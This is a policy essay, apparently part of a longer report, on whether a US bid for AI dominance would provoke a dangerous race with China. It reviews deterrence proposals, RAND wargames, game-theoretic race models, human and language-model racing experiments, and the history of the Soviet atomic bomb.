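Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a rival may not be able to detect the project for long. Better algorithms and chips will let developers do the same training with less hardware, and developers may learn to spread it over many sites. There would then be no single giant data centre to watch or attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. Hidden projects could also cause false alarms. If China knew that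 the United States had a secret project but not where it was, it might attack a data centre that was being used for something else.

The red lines are also unclear. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but no comparable event separates a better commercial model from a bid for world domination. A state might set the line so low that it threatened war over ordinary product launches, or so high that it might act only after the rival was too strong to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat works only if both sides believe it, and that AI keeps changing, so a line may no longer make sense a year later. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count agreeing on thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" that technology alone cannot solve.

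Escalation is the most serious worry. A well-funded project could use its own AI to fix security flaws and watch for intruders until hacking and covert sabotage no longer worked. Rivals who still wanted to stop the project would have only missiles left. Covert attacks could also escalate. Mueller notes that a victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination, which makes such attacks hard to deter by threatening punishment. A state whose data centre failed during a crisis might blame the wrong country.

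Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless think deterrence deserves more study. It could give researchers time to make AI safer, and an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war. They cannot tell whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is riskier.

If MAIM works, it preserves rivalry, because it prevents any one state from becoming dominant only as long as rivals keep spying on each other and stay ready to attack. If it fails, one state might become dominant, or the others might start a war trying to stop it. Either way, a national project seems unlikely to reach dominance peacefully without first persuading its rivals that they have nothing to fear.

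### RAND's crisis exercises

Nobody has seen how a government would react to a rival's bid for AGI, but RAND has simulated it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants met under a simulated National Security Advisor and had to recommend a course of action to the US president.

In the first round, participants read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claimed to have passed a threshold that counted as AGI and asked for direct government support.

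The participants disagreed about how to respond, and Predd and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to their beliefs about AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

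They also had trouble judging whether China could reach AGI in a year and whether the American company had reached it. They wanted the government to be able to make such judgments quickly for itself. Otherwise, it would depend on intelligence about China's plans and on the word of a company that wanted its help.

The exercise gives some support to the idea that one country's bid for AGI provokes another. Many of the options that participants discussed in response to a Chinese moonshot, such as more investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data, would have accelerated American development. But the same news led other participants to favour cooperation, and Predd and colleagues do not say how many people took each side. Girven, writing in RAND's newsletter, says that these exercises are meant for preparedness rather than prediction. All the participants played the Americans,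 so it would also be useful to know what a Chinese group would recommend on learning of an American moonshot.

### Who is promoting the idea of a race

The participants in the exercise learned about the Chinese programme from intelligence reports, whereas much of what Americans actually hear about China's ambitions comes from companies that compete with China.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, concluded in a chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed it with "When the Chips Are Down", a paper on technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. Drawing on this research, Rendall and colleagues attribute much of the lobbying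 to the technology industry. They think some of those involved probably believe what they say, while others may be exaggerating on purpose.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI argued that rules on using copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both said that a more democratic world depended on democracies building AGI first. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

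These companies may gain lighter regulation, public money and protection from foreign competitors if the government believes them. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it does not make them false. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, similarly states that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor". The commission does not sell AI, and although its members may have listened to people who do, they could also have reached this view by watching China's rise in other industries.

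Talk of an AI race can help start one, even if the talk begins as a sales pitch. Katzke and Futerman point out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of democracies using AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991". The phrase may reassure an American who remembers the end of the Cold War, but a Chinese official is more likely to remember 1991 as the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and to wonder whether China is meant to be next.

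Such fears could make the two sides more secretive and less willing to cooperate on safety. Each would then know less about what the other was doing and have more reason to assume the worst. Once both were racing, people who had warned of a race would seem to have been right.

In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a real race to AGI had not yet begun. Governments were putting relatively little money into frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many companies let anyone download their best models. They thought all three would be quite unlikely in a real race. In October 2026, they and Rendall still saw much less secrecy and control than in the nuclear arms race. They also noted that the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be surprising if it thought it was in a race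 for survival.

This evidence is stronger against a race between governments than against a race between companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A company could race with private money, and a company that was behind might publish its models to attract users and researchers while trying hard to catch up.

### What China wants from AI

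An American bid for dominance could create a rival only if China is not already racing. Experts who read the same Chinese policies disagree about whether it is.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. He said they were developing everything from chips to applications so that they could put AI to use. Lovely makes a similar argument about China's 2017 national AI plan in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He compares the plan's targets for 2030 with a market forecast for the same year, which put the American AI industry at $224 billion and the Chinese one at $155 billion. The targets were only slightly more optimistic than the forecast and would leave China short of global dominance. A government that expected AGI to transform its economy would presumably have aimed much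 higher.

But China set those targets in 2017, before anyone had built a modern chatbot. Johnson (2025) thinks President Xi assumes in his later statements that China will pursue AGI, even though Xi did not use the term. In April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi told the Politburo that China had to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson adds that the Party's phrase "new generation AI" has included generalisable intelligence since 2017. Yet Johnson finds that Xi gave equal weight to frontier breakthroughs and to spreading AI widely, which Xi might also do if he wanted a strong industry and had no particular interest in AGI.

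Chinese companies have been more direct. DeepSeek has presented AGI as its goal since its founding in 2023. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that his company's ultimate aim was superintelligence, which he expected to come after AGI. That February, Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over the next three years. So at least some Chinese companies have the same goal as their American competitors and are spending heavily to reach it.

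This makes it harder to dismiss the race as an American invention, but it does not show that the Chinese state has joined it. Alibaba also wants to sell cloud computing, which gives it a commercial reason to sound ambitious, and American companies announced the same goals years before the US government took much interest in them. Still, the Chinese government has a great deal of power over its companies. If it decided that AGI was vital to its security, it could turn to laboratories that already had the staff, computers and ambition.

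The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics or supporters might prefer. Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, while the government appears to care about many uses of AI and has not publicly committed to reaching superintelligence first, though it could have a secret programme. An American attempt to dominate AI would probably give Beijing a strong reason to make its companies' pursuit of AGI a national priority.

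### Whether China would race anyway

Many people in Washington doubt that American restraint would make much difference. Williams (2025) writes that the stakes of the contest over AI "will not permit either nation to relent", and quotes Xi calling technology the "front line and main battlefield" of international competition. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt founded, claimed in a January 2025 memo that the United States had better models but that China was better organised to pursue AGI (SCSP, 2025). If Williams and SCSP are right, an American slowdown might give China the lead.

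Katzke and Futerman show why a government might race for this reason even if it knew the dangers. Suppose the US government believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control of it, which could end in human extinction. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and considers that just as bad because China would then either lose control or dominate the United States. A government that cared only about its own survival would build superintelligence.

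But this assumes that Washington cannot change the 20 per cent figure. If an agreement with good inspections cut it to 5 per cent, the same government should wait. American policy can also raise the figure, for example by convincing Beijing that the United States is about to become unbeatable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on the same point. After discounting the benefits of winning, they give a state 3 points if it races alone or if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. A state therefore never does worse by racing, and does better if its opponent races. Their case against racing depends on the further benefits of cooperation and on the opponent being less likely to race if the state holds back. They argue that this is realistic because no country is certain to race whatever happens, but they decline to say what a state should do if its opponent were certain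 to race.

The United States could test China's intentions without stopping first. It could promise to limit certain training runs only if China did the same and allowed checks, and it would lose little if China refused. It could also keep competing in chips, products and scientific research without trying to reach superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman stress that wanting a general lead in technology is different from racing for a weapon that would put everyone else at its owner's mercy.

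China may not see the difference, especially if American officials blur it. Even if China would have raced anyway, an American bid for dominance could change how it raced. A government that expects to come second in a race for world domination has more reason to steal, sabotage, or cut corners on safety than one that expects to come second in an ordinary technology, which it can import or copy later.

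### Kreps's case for moving faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks speed could make the two countries safer. In her essay in a collection she wrote with colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but not how close their rivals are. States that cannot tell what a rival can do tend to prepare for the worst. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while still learning what to expect from each other.

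Kreps therefore wants to shorten the uncertain period. She also expects AGI to reduce misunderstandings once it exists. For example, a government considering a blockade could use AGI to simulate how the other side would interpret it and where the crisis might lead. If rival governments used similar methods, their forecasts might converge even if their aims still differed.

Her argument depends on each side being able to follow the other's progress. She assumes that governments could see each other's test results, the scale of training runs and how much energy data centres use, though she does not expect them to publish everything. She admits that a state that opens up may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. She hopes that both would still reveal enough, step by step, to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

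Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is the danger. He writes that companies in a hurry already cut corners, and that this will do more harm as AI becomes more powerful. He expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, better and more cheaply, whereas Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage is closer to right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and there is less to gain from shortening it further. The collection's editors think that much depends on whether competition makes countries less open, because Kreps's argument requires the race to be both fast and visible.

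Even if Kreps is right, her argument gives little support to a bid for dominance. She wants many governments and companies to build their own systems and share some of their methods, and she warns against treating AGI as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. A national project that hoped to become unbeatable would have strong reason to hide its progress, because rivals who could see it coming would know when to attack. That secrecy would also make the last months before AGI harder to interpret, which is when Kreps thinks a mistake is most likely.

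## Whether danger depends on the number of developers or on their hostility

A merger of laboratories could make a race safer by leaving fewer competitors, but those that remained might fear each other more, which would make it more dangerous. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that this fear would grow between the United States and China. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model that includes both the number of teams and their hostility. One can use it to calculate how much extra hostility would cancel the benefit of a merger, but not to determine whether a merger would make anyone more hostile, which is what people disagree about.

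### The model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

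The value of μ determines how much skill matters. If μ is 10, capabilities differ by several points on average, and a team that drops all its precautions gains only one point. If μ is 0.1, a careless team beats a careful one no matter how skilled the careful one is.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity parameter. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity in this sense is much milder than Schmitt's, since a company might have a high e only because losing would bankrupt it. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

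They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the truth, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since all the teams in this version are in the same position, they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

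Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and another team's win is worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, se, whenever it wins a race it would have lost. The expected gain is εse/μ.
- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

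If the gain were larger than the loss, every team would cut its safety further. They stop when the two are equal, so that se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is therefore:

**1 − μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and 0 otherwise.**

More teams make the race more dangerous because each one has less to lose by cutting corners. Cutting corners has the same benefit for a team with a one-in-two chance of winning as for a team with a one-in-ten chance, but it will often spoil the first team's own victory and rarely the second's.

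### How much hostility cancels a merger

If μ = 1, five teams with hostility e = 0.4 have en = 2, so the risk of disaster is 1 − 1/2, or 50 per cent. Two teams with e = 1 have the same en and therefore the same risk. A merger that reduced five teams to two but raised their hostility from 0.4 to 1 would therefore leave the risk unchanged. If hostility rose only to 0.7, the risk would fall to 29 per cent.

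Since only the product en matters here, merging five teams into two reduces the risk as long as hostility rises by a factor of less than 2.5. A smaller merger leaves less room for hostility to rise. If Washington merged three American laboratories and left two Chinese ones in the race, the number of teams would fall from five to three, and hostility could rise only from 0.4 to about 0.67 before the merger stopped reducing the risk. If hostility stayed at 0.4, the risk would fall to 17 per cent, but if it rose to 0.8, the risk would rise to 58 per cent.

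A merger can backfire like this only if the teams were on fairly good terms beforehand. Five teams with hostility of e = 0.8 face a risk of 75 per cent, and merging them into two would reduce it to 50 per cent even if hostility rose to 1. Within the model, then, someone who thinks the United States and China already dread each other's success has a good reason to favour fewer teams, while someone who agrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that no real race between governments has begun has more reason to worry about starting one.

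### What happens when teams know more

One might expect better information to calm everyone down. In the model it never makes the race safer than complete ignorance does.

If all teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff is then roughly s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, so overtaking is worthwhile when Δ is smaller than es. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest level at which the second team won't try to overtake, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 if the rival has e = 1, and 0.6 if the rival has e = 0.5.

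The overall risk is an average over all possible gaps. When μ is less than e, it is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). When μ is larger, it is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). Adding teams always increases the risk in this case, because the second-best of many teams is likely to be close behind the best.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, weak teams take risks and strong ones are more careful. A team chooses a safety level s = x/k, up to a maximum of 1, where k = en − e + 1. The risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) when μ is less than k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

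The merger that made no difference when nobody knew anything can now make a difference. With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Five teams, e = 0.4 | Two teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 68% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 60% | 67% |

In the model, five fairly friendly teams with full information are safer than two very hostile ones. This case is the most relevant if rival governments can follow each other's training runs, as Kreps hopes they will. But the model's teams can't attack anyone, so it leaves out the misjudged war that she fears.

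When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk rises from 56 per cent for two teams to 72 per cent for five, but with μ = 5 it falls from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. When skill matters this much, only a weak team takes risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four competitors than against one. Armstrong and colleagues still think that merging teams is usually the better policy, since splitting them up would help only in special circumstances and only if the new teams did not know each other's capabilities.

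### What the model can't settle

The formula treats hostility (e) and the number of teams (n) as separate variables, so n can change while e stays the same. Critics of a national project deny that a government could bring this about. They expect a merger of American laboratories to frighten Beijing, so that lowering n would raise e. Armstrong and colleagues list merging into joint projects as one way to build trust, which would lower both e and n. Either side can use the formula to work out what would follow if it were right about hostility, but not to determine which side is right. That may well depend on whether the merger brings rivals together or only unites one side against the other.

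The model also gives every pair of teams the same hostility, e. American laboratories probably mind each other's success less than they would mind a Chinese laboratory's. Suppose e is 0.2 between laboratories in the same country and 0.8 between countries. The average over all ten pairs of five laboratories is 0.56. If each country merges its own laboratories, only one pair remains, with e = 0.8, so average hostility rises even though no one has become more hostile. If we put these averages into the formula as a rough approximation, the risk still falls from 64 to 38 per cent. The merger would cancel that reduction only if it made the two countries more hostile to each other.

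The formula above doesn't cover a single dominant developer, because it assumes there is somebody to overtake. In the model, a lone team wins whatever it does, so it chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. But this result depends entirely on the assumption that a team can have complete safety whenever it wants. A real developer with no competitors could still misunderstand its own system, run out of patience, or want power more than it fears an accident. Even a perfectly careful developer could use a safe AI to become a dictator, and the model would count that as a success because it includes only accidents.

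Countries that aren't racing are also missing from the analysis. India has no team in a contest among American and Chinese laboratories, so its opinion of the winner doesn't affect the result. A losing team in the analysis can't steal the leader's model, blockade its chip supply or bomb its data centres, which are the reactions that opponents of a national project fear most.

### When losing costs too much

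Later models mostly keep two players and change what happens to the loser. This is related to hostility because a team that expects to lose everything if its rival wins will not want the rival to succeed, even if it doesn't dislike the rival.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two identical players who can each pay a cost I to deploy an AI worth V. The AI works with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If it works, the player who didn't deploy gets a share S of the value. The two players can then expect:

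- The first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- The other: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to go first if the first amount is larger. Both amounts include the same catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on whether (1 − 2S)πV is larger than I.

Suppose I is 10, π is one half, and the loser gets nothing. Each player wants to deploy first once the AI is worth more than 20. If D is 100, a player who deploys the AI can expect a loss until the AI is worth 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", because each player would rather deploy at a loss than let the other deploy first. If D rises to 1,000, the region extends from 20 to 1,020.

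A player who thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If it believes its own AI would work with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, and D is 100, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 10. That offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy an AI of any positive value. Distrust could therefore drive a race between two developers who both want to protect the world, even without hostility.

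The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy, because Tan compares deploying with being second. If both sides could wait, neither would suffer the catastrophe, and its size would matter a great deal. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The model therefore can't show whether real governments could stop, because it assumes they have already given up on stopping.

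Tan proposes sharing the prize. If the loser gets half, being first brings no advantage. With D at 100 in the example above, giving the loser about 45 per cent would be enough to delay deployment until it benefited the two players combined. The numbers are only illustrative, but Forethought's draft treaty, which caps China's share at about 24 per cent, looks ungenerous beside them. Tan varies the size of the catastrophe and the loser's share, but not the number of players. He says the cancellation would still hold with more than two, since every player would bear the same cost, but he leaves a full analysis of that case to later research.

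*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a more hopeful result by letting countries choose before the race begins. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up and spend less on reducing risk, and exactly one of them will build it. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of speeding up, both are likely to speed up. If the risks seem larger, they may still speed up, but an agreement to hold back becomes more stable. A large enough danger can therefore restrain countries in this model, but not in Tan's.

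The number of countries is fixed in this model too, and they all have the same information and the same view of the risks. In RAND's own exercises with American participants, people who had read the same reports disagreed sharply about both the information and the risks. An agreement that would be stable between two countries with the same beliefs might fail if only one country thought AGI was dangerous.

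*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, models the United States and China in a series of games where the losing side can fight back. In the first, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike, and each addition makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

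Root's games come closer than the 2013 model to representing the fear that a bid for dominance would provoke an attack, but they don't establish how likely an attack is. The modeller chooses the payoffs that determine whether sabotage is worthwhile, and nobody knows what either government thinks it would gain or lose by sabotaging the other. The games also include only two countries, so they can't show whether a third would join the stronger side or help the weaker one.

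### The gap between leader and follower

Some people favour a national project because it might widen the American lead, and a larger lead leaves more time to be careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this argument with a model of two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing state wins. The follower can still win, but its chance of doing so falls the further behind it is.

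The model's results also depend on two other numbers. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything. C is the harm from a catastrophe, relative to the value of winning safely. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, this model allows a catastrophe to be worse than a rival's complete victory.

Take two equally capable states, with W = 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (0.1 on the model's scale). Their formulas then give three outcomes:

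- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the prize, W, falls to 0.7, the two boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A smaller prize makes a pause easier to reach, much as Tan's prize-sharing does.

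If one state has a lead twice as large as the speed a follower gains by racing, the leader pauses even if it expects the follower to race, because it will probably win anyway. The follower keeps racing unless C is above about 3.9, since cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. It is much safer than a race between equals. The follower wins about 18 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in 15 per cent of those cases, so the total risk is a little under 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

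This supports the argument for a lead only if the lead already exists. The model doesn't include the period in which one state pulls ahead, when the other might copy it, spy on it or attack it. The model also ends when somebody builds superintelligence, although Roussel and colleagues accept that the loser might later build its own.

Roussel and colleagues vary the winner's advantage, W, and the gap between the players. But W combines hostility with military power and any benefits that spill over to the loser, so they can't say which of these matters most. They expect more players to make a pause harder, but they take this from Armstrong and colleagues and don't test it. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. The mathematics doesn't depend on that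 affiliation, but wishful thinking could more easily affect their claim that governments are coming closer to wanting a moratorium. Much of their evidence for that claim dates from 2023 and 2024.

### Races between people

None of these models shows how people behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 340 people raced online in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

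The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Suppose the game lasts nine rounds on average and each player must either always play Safe or always play Unsafe. Two Safe players expect 59 points each, made up of 9 from the rounds and half the prize. If one of them switches to Unsafe, that player expects 121.6 points before allowing for the setback, so switching is worthwhile only while the maximum risk is below 51.5 per cent. Two Unsafe players expect 68 points each before allowing for the setback, and one who switches to Safe expects only 5.4, so both keep playing Unsafe until the risk reaches 92.1 per cent. Between these two thresholds, neither player gains by switching alone, whether both are playing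 Safe or both are playing Unsafe.

These thresholds disappear if players can react to each other. Because people in the experiment tended to follow their opponents' choices, Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these strategies included, always playing Safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because an opponent who starts with Unsafe and then copies will win by half a step at very little risk. At the 90 per cent risk level, the only equilibrium was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent.

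The participants were less sensitive to risk than this suggests. After the first round they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that participants' general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction was correct.

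The clearest other pattern was that people imitated their opponents. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits the idea that one reckless developer makes others reckless, but doesn't prove it, because earlier rounds influenced both players.

The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. In the fullest analysis, people who were further behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This result barely met the usual standard of statistical significance, and did not meet it when the analysis left out each person's first choice. After a round in which the person had chosen Unsafe, the analysis estimated that people who were ahead took more risks.

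All the races were between two strangers, so the experiment didn't vary the number of competitors or their hostility. The gap between players changed as they played, but the researchers did not assign it. A player who may lose a few pounds is also hard to compare with a government that fears for its survival. And a player who let the other win was safe from the setback, while a country that lets its rival build a dangerous AI is still exposed to the danger.

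### Races between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and extended it to up to five players. In the two-player version, the models differed widely. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, while three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. People averaged 56 per cent, and their individual styles of play covered nearly the whole range.

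The races with three, four and five players are the only results here that compare different numbers of competitors. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Neither chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew, as the 2013 model would predict. But Pham and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because adding a player also changed the payoffs in each round and made the instructions longer.

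The models may not have understood the game well either. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The comparison with people didn't include this model, and the models it did include may have done better.

The design also attempts to vary hostility. Some prompts describe a company's executive as believing that rivals do better through mutual restraint, and others as believing that each can gain only at the others' expense. This is close to setting e by instruction, but language models follow such instructions very readily. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of an executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In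 people, a measured taste for risk made almost no difference. A model that races harder when told that its rivals are enemies is following its prompt, so its behavior is poor evidence of how the Chinese government would react to a merger of AI companies in California.

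## Whether earlier dominance lasted and kept the peace

The United States has twice been far ahead of every other country. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 it was the only great power. The atomic monopoly is more useful for judging how long a technological lead lasts, and the decades after the Cold War for judging whether dominance brings peace.

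### How the atomic monopoly ended

After Hiroshima, most experts thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and Vannevar Bush, who had helped oversee American wartime research, both expected it to take about twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. Groves and Bush knew better than almost anyone how hard the work had been, but a country that follows another already knows the work can be done.

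American intelligence forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became "more precise but less accurate" over time, in the words of the CIA's own account of the failure. In 1946 the Office of Research and Estimates expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it thought a bomb before 1951 almost impossible. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. It repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

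Soviet secrecy was one reason. Another, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, was that the analysts focused so much on Soviet intentions in general that they neglected the bomb. Some of their evidence could also mislead them. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reported that slow progress had greatly worried Soviet leaders in the summer of 1947. Slow progress could point to a late bomb, though a worried dictator can also speed up a project by giving it more people and money. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA was still studying Soviet production of heavy water in 1951. Heavy water was one of two materials suitable for a plutonium reactor, and the CIA did not know that the Soviet Union had chosen the other, graphite.

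Spies saved the Soviet Union time. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had worked on the bomb's design at Los Alamos. Lobner writes in *CIA’s 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet’s First Nuclear Test* that the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

The next American lead, in hydrogen bombs, lasted either nine months or three years, depending on what counts as catching up. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test of a hydrogen bomb. But the American device was about 25 times as powerful, and the Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955. Measuring a lead in AI raises the same difficulty.

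The United States kept a large nuclear advantage well after its four-year monopoly ended. In June 1950 it had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could then reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships.

### Why the United States did not stop it

A state with a decisive weapon could in principle use it to stop anyone else from getting one. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war spread among American planners after 1945. But striking first went against a powerful American ideal, so leaders who favoured it tended to hint at it rather than argue for it openly.

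They also lacked the means. One early war plan called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, and its planners were ready to lose up to 35 per cent of the bombers. The United States had nine bombs at the time, but the planners had no reliable information about the size of the stockpile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*.

More bombs might not have been enough. In May 1949 a committee of officers told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that it expected an atomic air offensive to do great damage to Soviet industry but not, by itself, to make the Soviet Union surrender (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The Soviet army could meanwhile have advanced into Western Europe, where it greatly outnumbered the Americans and their allies.

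The bomb was also hard to use as a threat. Washington and Moscow were arguing about issues like who should govern the countries of Eastern Europe, and nobody expected the United States to destroy Soviet cities over those. In June 1948, while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The bomb did not deter him from the blockade, though he probably feared it, since he was careful not to shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city.

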